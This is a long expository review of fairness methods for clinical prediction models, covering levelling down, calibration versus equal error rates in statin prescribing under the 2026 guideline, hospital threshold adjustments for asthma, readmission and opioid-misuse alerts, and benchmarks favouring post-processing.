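Some philosophers hold that inequality is bad in itself, even when removing it benefits nobody. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down is consistent with this view. Critics answer that, on this view, a city that abolished public housing to end unequal access to it would have improved matters in at least one respect. Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so they would weigh the gain in equality against the loss. They could therefore defend levelling down more easily when it leads to a few unnecessary phone calls than when it leads to a missed cancer.

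*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) offers a narrower defense based on the cause of the gap. It argues that people should not face different risks of error because of their race or another protected trait, so a difference in error rates is a warning sign but not always unfair. On this view, the part of the opioid gap that disappeared when Wang and colleagues removed race from the inputs is the most clearly unfair. The remaining 16 points need more investigation, because some of the other inputs may stand in for race while others may reflect real differences in risk.

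Scarcity is a stronger defense. If a clinic has staff to call only 200 patients, calling more patients from one group means calling fewer from the other. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates this unavoidable levelling down from any that the fairness method adds. Many opioid programs are short of staff, so the defense could apply to them. But it doesn't explain the result for the boosted trees, because the correction increased the share of patients flagged from 48% to 51% while removing flags from Black patients.

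Levelling down can also be a form of protest. Benton County in Oregon once suspended all marriage licenses while a court decided whether same-sex couples could marry, and many gay and lesbian residents supported this. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer could similarly hold back a model's performance for the favored group until someone improves it for the others. They doubt that this justifies current practice, since most levelling down in machine learning is unintentional. In medicine, this kind of protest would also harm patients.

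Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose a minimum standard for each group, such as a TPR of at least 70%. Making the better-served group worse off does not help meet it. They tested this on US income data, where the model predicted high incomes less often for women than for men. The usual method of equalizing rates raised women's rate and lowered men's. A minimum standard raised women's rate to the same level as the usual method did, but left men's unchanged and lost less accuracy. Raising women's rate all the way to men's reduced accuracy more than the usual method. They measured the full trade-off between rates and accuracy on the training data, so the results on new people would be less clear-cut. *OxonFair* (2024), a fairness toolkit, offers such minimum standards and a setting that lets a correction add flags but not remove them.

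In the opioid data, requiring a TPR of at least 70% for dropout would change nothing for Black patients, whose TPR with the boosted trees is already 79%. White patients' TPR would have to rise from 56% to 70%, which would raise their FPR from 30% to about 45%, judging from the rates the boosted trees reached after other corrections. The TPR gap would shrink from 23 points to 9, but the clinic would flag about 60% of all its patients, which may be more than its staff can follow up.

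Constrained training came close to this outcome. With the boosted trees, it raised White patients' TPR for dropout to 75% and lowered Black patients' only from 79% to 76%, and accuracy rose slightly. However, White patients' FPR increased to 50%, so the smaller gap again came with many false alarms. Group-specific thresholds could probably have reached similar rates, since these rates appear to lie close to the model's original ROC curves.

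Someone still has to choose the number for a minimum standard, and the standard permits any gap above it. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) also discusses judging a model by its accuracy for the worst-served group, which avoids a fixed number but still places no limit on the gap. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) requires that groups benefit equally and that no group end up worse off than it would be without the correction. If each group already has the threshold that serves it best, changing the thresholds of a finished model cannot meet both requirements.

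## Statin prescribing: equal error rates or calibrated risk

Opioid clinics have no agreed threshold for a dropout score, so researchers could move it freely, but a national guideline sets the threshold for heart disease. US doctors decide whether to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, largely by a patient's estimated chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. From 2013 until March 2026, the main threshold was 7.5%. In two 2022 studies, Stanford researchers trained heart-risk models to have more equal error rates across groups. When they enforced this strongly, a score of 7.5% no longer matched an actual risk of 7.5%.

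### What the guideline assumes

The guideline's calculator, the Pooled Cohort Equations, had separate formulas for Black women, white women, Black men and white men. The guideline recommended that doctors consider a statin for patients with a risk of at least 7.5%, and a more intensive one from 20%. These thresholds came from randomized trials and were the risk levels at which the expected benefit of lower cholesterol exceeded the expected harm of side effects.

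That reasoning depends on a calibrated score. Agata Foryciarz, who led one of the two studies, explains in Stanford HAI's *Ensuring the Fairness of Algorithms that Predict Patient Disease Risk* (2022) that patients whose risk the calculator overstates may take a drug they don't need, and patients whose risk it understates may miss treatment that could have prevented heart disease.

Miscalibration also unintentionally changes the risk at which doctors treat patients. If women with a predicted risk of 7.5% have an actual risk of 5%, a doctor who follows the guideline's 7.5% threshold will start treating women at that lower risk.

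### Net benefit

Net benefit combines the two kinds of error into one number, using the threshold itself to weigh them. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, give the standard formula, which amounts to

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × *t* / (1 − *t*)) / number of patients,

where *t* is the risk at which the benefit and harm of treatment balance.

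Of 1,000 patients with a risk of exactly 7.5%, 75 will have a heart attack or stroke and 925 won't. If treating all 1,000 breaks even, the benefit to the 75 equals the harm to the 925. A false positive therefore has a weight of 75/925, or 0.081, relative to a true positive, so the harm from about 12 needless prescriptions offsets the benefit of one useful one.

Suppose a clinic lowers one group's threshold to raise its TPR, which adds 10 true positives and 200 false positives per 1,000 patients. Net benefit changes by 10 − 200 × 0.081, a loss of about 6 per 1,000, which is as bad as missing six more future heart attacks or strokes with no reduction in false positives. Treating more patients raises net benefit only if their average risk exceeds *t*, and the 210 added patients have an average risk of 10/210, or 4.8%, which is below *t*. The TPR gap might still shrink, and the change would then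 look like a success in a study that reported only the gap.

The term "false positive" is also misleading in prevention. Of 100 patients with a true risk of 10%, about 90 will not have a heart attack or stroke. They all count as false positives, even though the guideline was right to offer them statins.

### Why calibrated scores have unequal error rates

Suppose a score takes only two values, 15% and 3%, and both are accurate in both groups. Group B has more high-risk patients than group A. Doctors treat everyone scored above 7.5%.

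| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scored 15% | 300 | 600 |
| Patients scored 3% | 700 | 400 |
| Patients who go on to have an event | 66 | 102 |
| Of these, treated | 45 | 90 |
| TPR | 68% | 88% |
| FPR | 27% | 57% |

Patients with the same risk get the same treatment regardless of group, yet the TPR gap is 20 percentage points and the FPR gap is 30. The gaps arise because a larger share of group B's patients lies above the threshold, both among those who later fall ill and among those who don't.

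A clinic could close the TPR gap in two ways. It could withhold statins from 136 of B's high-risk patients, picked at random because their scores are identical, which would lower B's net benefit by 11 per 1,000. Or it could treat 441 of A's low-risk patients, which would lower A's net benefit by 21 per 1,000. A program that minimizes the total loss would choose the first option. It would deny statins to patients with a 15% risk in the group with more disease and still leave an FPR gap of 17 points.

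A model can be calibrated in every group and also satisfy equalized odds only in special cases, such as when it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same distribution of risk. Pfohl and colleagues therefore expect a well-fitted model to be calibrated in every group and to violate equalized odds whenever disease rates differ. In their view, a gap in error rates between such groups is not evidence that the model is unfair.

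### Models trained for equal error rates

Both Stanford studies built the requirement of equal error rates into training and did not test post-processing to achieve it. The researchers expected this approach to give a better trade-off, but later benchmark results cast doubt on that.

Foryciarz's team used records of 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 from six long-running US heart studies to compare three models. The first was an ordinary risk model. The second used group recalibration, in which the researchers fitted a separate curve from score to observed risk for Black women, Black men, women of other races and men of other races, then replaced each score with the value on its group's curve. The third was penalized during training for differences in error rates between groups at the 7.5% and 20% risk thresholds.

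The table shows the actual risk of patients who scored exactly at each threshold, calculated from the calibration errors the team measured.

| Model | Actual risk at a score of 7.5% | Actual risk at a score of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Trained for equalized odds | 4.2% | 43.6% |

The equalized odds model reduced the standard deviation of false positive rates across the four groups from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points at the 7.5% threshold. But a doctor using it would start statins in people whose actual risk was about 4%, and would not class patients as high-risk until their actual risk was about 44%. Its AUC was 0.822, against 0.827 for the uncorrected model, so a study that reported only AUC would have missed nearly all of this miscalibration.

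Group recalibration improved calibration at a risk score of 7.5% in every group, but it nearly doubled the spread in missed cases between groups. It was unreliable at 20% because few patients had scores that high. Black men who scored 20% before recalibration had an actual risk of about 17%. Among those who scored 20% afterwards, the actual risk was about 27%, with a wide margin of error. The study had only 2,562 people for fitting the curves and another 2,562 for testing them. A hospital with few minority patients might do better to leave a nearly calibrated score alone.

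A revised version of the Pooled Cohort Equations had the smallest overall calibration error in the comparison, about half a percentage point. But at the 7.5% and 20% risk thresholds used in statin prescribing, its calibration differed more between groups than the uncorrected new model's did.

Pfohl and colleagues' much larger study used insurance records of 5.8 million Americans aged 40 to 75 with no history of heart disease or statin use. The estimated ten-year rate of heart attack or stroke was 13.6% among Black patients, 11.0% among white patients, 10.4% among Hispanic patients and 8.3% among Asian patients. About 82% of patients dropped out of the data before ten years, so the researchers gave more weight to similar patients who stayed.

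They compared ordinary training on all patients with four alternatives: separate models for each group, penalties on differences in AUC or average error, training that favors the worst-served group, and a penalty for violating equalized odds. They calculated net benefit as the heart attacks and strokes that statins would prevent minus the harms of treatment, assuming that a statin cuts everyone's risk by 27.5%.

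Once the threshold was adjusted for miscalibration, no method gave any racial group or either sex more net benefit than ordinary training. In the ordinary model, Black patients had the highest true and false positive rates and Asian patients the lowest, in line with their disease rates. As the equalized odds penalty grew, these differences shrank towards zero and the AUC fell in every group.

The strongest penalties pulled the scores towards the average risk. If nearly everyone scores around 11%, nearly everyone is above 7.5% and almost no one is above 20%, so error rates match because the model barely distinguishes between patients. The model then overestimates risk for low-risk patients and underestimates it for high-risk patients, as Foryciarz's model did. A light penalty did little harm and improved calibration, but only because the ordinary model had overstated risk.

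Most of the lost net benefit came from miscalibration rather than the lower AUC, so Pfohl and colleagues could recover most of it by choosing thresholds that matched the actual risk. But differences in error rates then became at least as large as in the ordinary model.

The result doesn't seem limited to heart disease. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020), Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah applied fairness penalties to 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute, with outcomes including death in hospital, long stays and readmission. Penalties for unequal error rates worsened performance within nearly every group, and usually calibration too. Penalties for unequal average scores had more varied effects, and one raised the AUC for readmission among Black patients at Stanford from 0.66 to 0.69. The researchers note that their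 penalties may exaggerate the trade-off compared with training under a strict constraint.

### The same target reached through thresholds

Group-specific thresholds don't change the risk scores or their calibration. They cause harm by treating patients with the same risk differently. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with diabetes screening, which benefits a typical patient whose risk is above 1.5%. The example uses survey data on 18,000 US adults and a model that included race.

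If a clinic screened everyone with a diabetes risk of at least 1.5%, it would miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. To miss 0.7% in both groups, it would have to lower the threshold to 0.9% for white patients and raise it to 2.5% for Asian patients. Closing this gap of less than two percentage points would harm people in both groups, because the clinic would screen white patients who can expect net harm from screening and skip Asian patients who can expect a net benefit.

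The objection to equalizing error rates doesn't apply to all post-processing, since group recalibration aims for equal calibration instead. For a yes-or-no decision, recalibrating each group is equivalent to setting group-specific thresholds. Suppose the treatment threshold is 7.5%, and patients in group B who score 5% have an actual risk of 7.5%. Recalibrating their scores to 7.5% flags the same people as lowering B's threshold to 5%. A hospital can therefore use separate thresholds to start treatment at the same actual risk in every group, which leaves error rates unequal, or to equalize error rates, which means starting treatment at different risks.

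Calibrating risk scores sometimes also narrows the gap in error rates. *Beyond Traditional Risk Scores*, a 2026 review, cites a study of 109,490 patients in which models of ten-year heart and stroke risk had a lower true positive rate (TPR) for women and tended to underestimate their risk. Recalibrating women's scores upwards would identify more women at risk and bring their treatment closer to the guideline. It may not close the TPR gap, because women also have a lower rate of disease.

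### The 2026 guideline

A new guideline appeared in *Circulation* on March 13, 2026, according to the clinical bulletin EBM Focus. It replaced the Pooled Cohort Equations with a calculator called PREVENT, which uses kidney function but not race. Khan and Eaton describe PREVENT as more accurate and up to date in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. The American Heart Association's *Dyslipidemia 2026* lists the new categories of ten-year risk: low (under 3%), borderline (3% to under 5%), intermediate (5% to under 10%) and high (10% or more).

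The thresholds fell partly because PREVENT's risk estimates are about 40% to 50% lower than the old calculator's, according to the American Heart Association. If PREVENT is right, patients whom the old calculator scored at 7.5% have a risk of roughly 4%. The association also says that statins did more good than harm in trials of patients whose ten-year risk was 3% or more.

Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, used national survey data on 24,199 adults to separate the effects of the new risk calculator and the lower treatment threshold. With the new calculator and the old 7.5% threshold, 10.4 million fewer Americans would take or qualify for a statin. Lowering the threshold to 5%, the guideline's strongest recommendation, adds back 7.4 million, for a net fall of 3.0 million.

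The guideline also has a weaker recommendation for people whose risk is at least 3% and for people aged 30 to 59 whose 30-year risk is at least 10%. If doctors follow that too, the total rises by 20.8 million. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports a similar estimate of nearly 25 million.

These thresholds change the result of the earlier example, in which a lower threshold added 10 true positives and 200 false positives per 1,000 patients. Each false positive offsets 0.053 of a true positive at a 5% threshold and 0.031 at 3%. The same change therefore gives a net loss of 0.5 true positives per 1,000 patients at 5% and a net gain of 3.8 at 3%. Both Stanford studies calculated their results at 7.5% and 20%, so their figures don't apply to the new guideline, but calibration and equal error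 rates conflict at any threshold.

The change also affected racial groups differently. Under the stronger recommendation, the share of Black adults taking or qualifying for a statin fell by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for white, 1.1 for Hispanic and 0.9 for Asian adults. Under the weaker recommendation, that share rose by 6.2 points for Black adults and by 11.0 to 12.5 points for the other groups. Diao and colleagues think this is probably because race, which had raised Black patients' scores, was removed. They warn that gaps in recommended treatment may widen, since Black Americans die of heart disease more often and already receive statins less often than the guidelines advise.

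Whether the switch to PREVENT harms Black patients depends on how well the old formulas and PREVENT are calibrated for them. If the old formulas overstated their risk, some patients will no longer get a statin they didn't need, but if PREVENT understates it, some will go without one that would have helped. The survey recorded risk factors but not later heart attacks, so its data can't be used to check the calibration of either.

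In Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' diabetes data, a model without race estimated a risk of 1.15% for some Asian patients whose actual risk was close to 2%. Under that model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a screening that they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would have had one they didn't need. PREVENT may avoid some of these errors because it has more inputs than their model, which used only age and body mass index. Adding race back to a score would raise legal questions.

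### What calibration can hide

Calibration is a weak requirement by itself. In the two-group example, a calculator could give everyone in group A a score of 6.6%, the group's average risk. The score would be perfectly calibrated, but all of group A would fall below 7.5%, and doctors would miss the 45 future events they would have caught with the better score. Net benefit for A would fall from 24 per 1,000 to zero. Pfohl and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that a model can be calibrated for a group and still predict its outcomes poorly, and that checking calibration won't show how much a better model would have helped.

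An unequal TPR can be a sign of such a problem, but it can result from either poor prediction or a difference in disease rates. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues consider error rates useful when the task should be equally hard for every group, as in speech recognition, where systems made twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. Reading a biopsy slide is arguably closer to speech recognition in this respect than predicting a heart attack ten years ahead is, so the case against equal error rates is probably weaker for medical images than for risk scores.

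A risk score may also be calibrated only for the groups that someone checked. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) discusses SCORE2, a European heart-risk score that its developers calibrated to the average risk in each of four regions. In the Netherlands, the score performed worse for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin.

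Another assumption is that treatment helps and harms everyone with the same risk equally. If side effects were worse in one group, the best threshold for that group would be higher, and a common threshold would hide unequal harm. Diao and colleagues cite evidence that statins reduce heart attacks and strokes by similar proportions in women and men, which supports a common threshold for both sexes. Patients can still differ in how they weigh a daily pill against a distant risk.

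These objections may partly explain why researchers still favor equal error rates. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, a 2025 review, finds that clinical prediction studies most often define fairness as equal opportunity or equalized odds, and it describes choosing between measures as a policy decision.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

All of these measures compare a score with recorded outcomes, and the records may be less complete for some groups. Suppose patients in one group have a true risk of 10%, but the records capture only seven of every ten heart attacks and strokes. A model trained on those records would estimate these patients' risk at 7%, below the old 7.5% threshold, and a calibration check against the same records would not reveal the error.

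Chohlas-Wood and colleagues showed this with diabetes. Their survey recorded both a blood test and whether a doctor had ever diagnosed the disease. A model trained only on doctors' diagnoses underestimated risk in every group, and the error was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, probably because they see doctors less often. Including race in the model didn't prevent these errors.

In the best-known case, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019, a US program used an algorithm to choose patients for extra preventive care. According to Chakradeo and colleagues, the algorithm predicted health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Black patients had less access to care and so cost less, which made them appear healthier than white patients with the same conditions, and the algorithm selected too few of them. A score can be perfectly calibrated to cost and still understate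 need, so recalibrating it to cost would not have helped. Revising the algorithm to stop relying on cost corrected the disparity.

Equal opportunity has one advantage over calibration if the records miss cases at random. The recorded cases are then a fair sample of the true ones, so the measured TPR is still correct, while the calibration check is misleading. But cases rarely go missing at random. People who seldom see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses and risk factors, so a model is likely to give low scores to the patients whose illness the records miss. The measured TPR is then higher than the true TPR.

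Pfohl and colleagues' insurance data could have this weakness, since they identified heart attacks and strokes from diagnosis codes, and they state that their conclusions assume the records are equally accurate in every group. Where that assumption fails, they recommend checking calibration against a better measure of the outcome, as Obermeyer's team did. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe another option when only the flawed outcome is available. A model that has to predict cost can estimate need more accurately if it uses only signs of current health and leaves out demographics and past spending. A hospital that bought its model can't make that change, and adjusting thresholds against the same flawed records won't show how many patients those records leave out.

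## Hospitals where changing the threshold narrowed the gap

Two US teams report that they narrowed gaps in missed cases without retraining a model. One works with NYC Health + Hospitals, New York City's public hospital system, which adjusted thresholds on two models in its electronic records. The other, in Chicago, recalibrated a model that finds opioid misuse in clinical notes. Both corrections met the standards each team had set, but those standards leave out some of the burdens on patients and staff.

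### New York's definition of success

Mackin, Major and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*, audited one model that predicts acute visits for asthma and another that predicts unplanned readmissions. They compared the share of cases each model missed by race and ethnicity, sex, language and insurance. The asthma model's largest gaps were between racial and ethnic groups, and the readmission model's were between types of insurance, so the team corrected only those gaps.

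They tried two methods: group-specific thresholds, and reject option classification, which reverses decisions near the threshold according to group. A correction succeeded if it met three conditions:

- Every subgroup's gap in missed cases was under 5 percentage points.
- Accuracy fell by less than 10%.
- The alert rate changed by less than 20%.

Group-specific thresholds met all three, and reject option classification did not.

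HIMSS's *Equitable Healthcare* (2026), a conference session evidently about the same project, adds that both models were commercial products. To choose its methods, the team reviewed the literature and piloted the most cited ones. It found the documentation for existing open-source tools sparse and outdated, so it wrote its own code and released it with a playbook for hospitals with few resources.

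Two of the paper's four authors work in the hospital system's population health office and two at New York University, so the definition of success came at least partly from the organization that uses the models. The limit on alerts is the most practical part of that definition, because most studies of post-processing report accuracy and gaps but not how many more patients staff would have to handle.

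### What the three limits allow

To show how much these limits allow, the table applies them to four corrections for two invented groups, A and B, in which the model finds 80% and 70% of the ill patients. The accuracy and alert figures cover both groups combined.

| Correction | TPR gap | Accuracy | Alerts | Within all three limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 75% | 700 | No |
| Equalized odds, with some random decisions | 0 | 70% | 760 (+9%) | Yes |
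| A's threshold raised | 0 | 75% | 660 (−6%) | Yes |
| B's threshold lowered, yes/no model | 0 | 67% | 907 (+30%) | No |
| B's threshold lowered, bell-shaped scores | 0 | 71% | 816 (+17%) | Yes |

The first two corrections are levelling down, because each misses 20 more ill patients in A and finds no more in B, yet both pass comfortably. Lowering B's threshold finds 20 more ill patients, but it passes only if the model ranks patients well enough to limit the extra alerts. A hospital could therefore meet New York's standard by finding more ill patients in B or fewer in A.

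The accuracy limit adds little to the alert limit. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients return to hospital, and a model flags 150 patients, 50 of them correctly, for an accuracy of 85%. With 20% more alerts, the model would flag 30 more patients, and accuracy would fall only to 82% even if all 30 were false alarms. The accuracy limit matters mainly when a correction removes many flags from one group and adds about as many to another.

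It also matters whether the alert limit applies to all patients or to each group. In the last row of the table, total alerts rise by 17%, but alerts for group B rise by 31%. If one clinic treats most of group B, its staff would notice a much larger change than the hospital average. The limit on gaps can also hide differences between subgroups. If the hospital compares each subgroup with one reference group, a subgroup 4 points above the reference and another 4 points below it both pass, although they are 8 points apart.

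The failure of reject option classification is surprising, because it was among the best methods in the comparison by Dang and colleagues. The results may differ because the studies used different standards. Dang and colleagues let the method move the main threshold to raise balanced accuracy, which can greatly increase the number of alerts when the outcome is rare. In the earlier example with 50 ill patients in 1,000, the lower threshold improved balanced accuracy but raised the number of alerts from 30 to 120. Plain accuracy fell from 96% to 89%, which New York's standard would allow, but the rise in alerts would far exceed its 20% limit.

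The New York readmission threshold would change for a patient who turns 65 and moves to Medicare, the federal program for older people, even if the patient's health stayed the same. Because the team corrected one attribute per model, it would also need to check that the gaps for sex and language had not widened, as gaps for uncorrected attributes sometimes did in the larger comparison.

### The opioid misuse classifier

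In an older Chicago study, *Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier*, Thompson, Sharma and colleagues (2021) audited a model that reads the notes in hospital patients' records and flags likely opioid misuse. They used an original dataset of 1,000 records and a validation set of 53,974 from a second health system. The model missed 32% of the Black patients who misused opioids, compared with 17% of the White patients who did. "Heroin" and "substance abuse" were among the most influential terms for every group.

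Recalibrating the scores after training eliminated the gap in missed cases and barely changed the groups' other error rates. For a yes-or-no flag, this recalibration has the same effect as moving thresholds.

The missed Black patients also had higher risk scores for death and readmission than the missed White patients, and a higher risk score for death than the Black patients the model had found. The gap in missed cases therefore understated the harm. Lowering the threshold may not have reached the sickest patients, because it first adds those who scored just below the old threshold.

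The correction probably reduced predictive performance only slightly because the model ranked patients so well. *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier* reports an AUC of 0.98 when the model used only the first 24 hours of notes, while the models of dropout from opioid treatment had AUCs below 0.70. In the same validation study, for every 100 cases among all patients, the model found 78 and raised about 30 false alarms at a threshold of 0.50. At 0.35, it found 86 and raised about 42, so each additional case found added one or two false alarms. In the bell-shaped example, each additional case found in group B added nearly five.

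These figures allow a rough estimate of how many more alerts staff would receive. If the same trade-off held among Black patients, raising their TPR from 68% to 83% would find 15 more cases and add about 15 false alarms for every 100 cases. If 3% of Black patients misuse opioids, alerts would rise from about 27 to 36 per 1,000 Black patients. That is a third more alerts, although the FPR would rise by only half a percentage point.

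Some of those false alarms may be correct. The validation study compared the model with what patients told staff in a screening interview. In 1,081 cases, the uncalibrated model flagged a patient whose interview was negative. A reviewer read the charts and found at least probable misuse in 533 of them. Under-reporting also hides some of the cases the model missed, so if one group is less willing to tell hospital staff about drug use, the measured gap between groups will be wrong.

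### A retrained model with a different gap

According to HealthITAnalytics' *Machine Learning, Natural Language Processing Addresses Bias*, Thompson's team regarded the audit as a step to take before deployment. The group then trained a new model, SMART-AI, which Afshar, Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe in *Development and multimodal validation of a substance misuse algorithm*. It looks for misuse of alcohol, opioids and other drugs. They trained it on 54,915 patients at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago and tested it on 16,917 patients from the following year, 2020. Before testing, they had to recalibrate it for all patients together because the pandemic had changed who was in hospital.

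SMART-AI missed 18% of Black patients and 19% of White patients with any kind of misuse, using the same threshold for both groups. More training data probably helped, so retraining on more data may be a better solution than recalibration for hospitals that can do it. SMART-AI was also tested on later patients, which is stronger evidence than closing a gap on past patients, but that test did not include the recalibrated model.

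The gap in wrong flags remained, as 29% of the Black patients whom SMART-AI flagged had no misuse, compared with 22% of the White patients it flagged. The error rates in the paper imply about 24 false alarms per 1,000 Black patients and 13 per 1,000 White patients. Afshar and colleagues suggest that the model may overestimate risk for Black patients, and that a hospital could consider a post-processing correction before deployment. They also warn that a wrong flag for drug misuse can carry a stigma.

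Correcting this gap would work against the correction that Thompson's team made. Raising the threshold for Black patients would remove some of the wrong flags, but the screen would also miss more Black patients who need treatment. The choice depends on what happens after a flag. At Rush, a flag was meant to lead to a second screen to confirm it, which makes a wrong flag less harmful than a wrong diagnosis, as long as staff treat the flag as unconfirmed.

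### What alerts cost staff

Rush planned to replace screening interviews by nurses and social workers with SMART-AI. The tool was expected to produce 39 alerts for alcohol, 26 for opioids and 16 for other drugs per 1,000 patients. According to *The Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support Tool Using Natural Language Processing*, the protocol for a study of the tool, the addiction care team judged this workload acceptable. This standard differed from New York's because the people who would answer the alerts decided how many they could handle. The alerts might have reduced the total work, since staff had interviewed only 54% of hospitalized patients in 2020.

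Other hospitals have less room to lower a threshold. *Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time* describes an alert that identifies emergency patients for a trial of addiction treatment. Its developers set the threshold to limit false alarms, even if that meant missing cases, because few staff were available to review patients and because clinicians start to ignore alerts when they receive too many. Lowering one group's threshold there would either overload the staff or force the hospital to raise another group's.

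Estimates of alerts per 1,000 patients can also greatly understate how often staff are interrupted. Afshar, Resnik and colleagues studied SMART-AI's opioid alert at the University of Wisconsin's hospital from March to October 2023 (*Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults*, 2024). The alert appeared every time someone opened a flagged patient's chart, until someone acted on it. The model flagged 157 hospital stays but produced 4,328 alerts, with a median of 10 per stay. Staff dismissed about 90% of the alerts without recording a reason.

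A lower threshold for one group would therefore add far more interruptions than flagged patients. A hospital that applied New York's 20% limit would need to decide whether to count flagged patients or alerts. Showing each alert once per clinician might reduce the burden more than any change of threshold, though the Wisconsin team thought repeated alerts helped remind doctors of the addiction service.

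Building and introducing the software cost $355,700, and running it for the eight months cost another $106,100, nearly all of it for technical staff. Changing a threshold in an existing system should cost much less, but someone still has to audit the groups, choose the thresholds and repeat the audit when the patient population changes.

### Evidence on patients' outcomes

The Wisconsin study used one threshold for everyone, so it doesn't test a fairness correction, but it does show that flagging patients doesn't necessarily improve their outcomes. The alert led to a consultation with the addiction service in only 34 of the 157 flagged stays (22%). Among all hospitalized adults, 1.51% had such a consultation, compared with 1.35% in the same months of the two previous years. After adjustment, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and the study was designed only to show that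 the new system was no worse. The share who received medication for opioid addiction was also about the same.

Readmissions fell more clearly. Among patients who saw the addiction service, 13.7% were readmitted within 30 days in the earlier period and 7.9% in the later one, which the study counts as about 16 readmissions avoided. The alert can't easily explain the whole fall, because at the earlier rate the 34 patients whose consultations came through it would have had only about five readmissions. Preventing all five would account for less than a third of the fall. The repeated alerts may have prompted other consultations indirectly, or the patients seen in the two periods may have differed. Among all hospitalized adults, the readmission rate did not change.

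The University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health's *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment* describes the result as comparing patients referred by the AI with those referred by their doctors. The 2024 preprint instead compares everyone who had a consultation before the alert with everyone who had one afterwards, which is weaker evidence about the alert.

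Black patients made up 11.5% (53 of 460) of those who saw the addiction service before the alert and 16.5% (44 of 267) afterwards. The alert may have reached patients whom doctors had overlooked, but the numbers are small and the differences in race between the two periods were not statistically significant. Only 6% of the hospital's patients were Black, compared with 37% of those in the Rush test, so the Wisconsin hospital would struggle to check whether a threshold chosen in Chicago suited its own patients.

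The recent review *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management* reports that fairness audits of such tools remain uncommon. It found a deployed AI screening tool only for opioids. None of the studies that Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed took place in real care, so they could not measure whether patients did better.

An effect on readmissions would probably be hard to measure, judging by data from Chicago and Wisconsin. Rush's 2020 test data included 183 Black patients who misused opioids and no other substance. Thompson's correction would have to raise their TPR by 15 points to match that of White patients, which would flag about 27 more of them in a year. If 22% of those flags led to a consultation, the addiction service would see about six more patients. If each consultation reduced the chance of readmission by 5.8 points, the most favorable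 reading of the Wisconsin result, the hospital would avoid about one readmission every three years. A study would need many hospitals to detect an effect of that size. A single hospital could more realistically count how many of the newly flagged patients received treatment.

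## Benchmarks that favour post-processing

A hospital that adjusts a threshold can't tell whether another method would have closed the same gap with less loss of predictive performance, but researchers can test this by training many models on the same data. In the largest such test, reported in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models and found that group-specific thresholds on the most accurate one matched or beat every other fairness method they could run.

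### One frontier for a thousand models

Cruz and Hardt took most of their data from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs. They used it for five prediction tasks, including income, employment and health insurance, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each. They also used one health dataset, the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey.

They combined four ordinary types of model with five fairness methods, two that change the data before training and three that change the training itself. Including the models trained without a fairness method, this gave 20 combinations. On each dataset, they trained every combination 50 times with different settings, which gave 1,000 models to compare.

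Each model has an accuracy and an equalized odds difference, which here means the largest gap in TPR or FPR between any two racial groups. A model with 80% accuracy and a gap of 0.10 is worse than one with 81% and 0.08. The models that no other model beats on both measures form the accuracy-fairness frontier, which shows the highest accuracy available at each gap size.

For post-processing, Cruz and Hardt drew the frontier from a single model, the most accurate one regardless of fairness. They calculated its best thresholds for every permitted gap, from zero up to the model's own gap in steps of 0.01, and tested them on held-out records. On all the datasets, the resulting frontier matched or beat the other models, within the 95% margin of error.

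### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt argue that other methods looked better than post-processing in earlier studies because of two errors. One was comparing methods that leave gaps of different sizes. Post-processing software usually closes a gap completely, while training methods usually leave some of it. For example, a training method with 80% accuracy and a gap of 0.05 looks more accurate than post-processing with 78% accuracy and no gap, but post-processing might have reached 81% if it too had left a gap of 0.05. Cruz and Hardt therefore wrote a linear program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap, and released it as free software.

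The other error is to compare fairness methods applied to different models. If a study compares boosted trees trained with a fairness constraint to post-processed logistic regression, the boosted trees may do better only because the underlying model predicts better.

Unprocessing removes this difference. It takes the scores of a model trained under a fairness constraint and gives each group the threshold that maximizes accuracy, ignoring the gap. The result is, in effect, the unconstrained model that the fairness method started from. Researchers can then post-process it back to the original gap and check whether any accuracy was lost. On the income data, models trained for fairness had high accuracy and large gaps after unprocessing, similar to ordinary models.

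Unprocessing hardly changes an ordinary model. When scores are calibrated within every group, the same threshold is best for every group. It equals the harm of a false positive divided by the combined harm of a false positive and a false negative. Accuracy counts the two errors equally, so the threshold is 0.5 for everyone.

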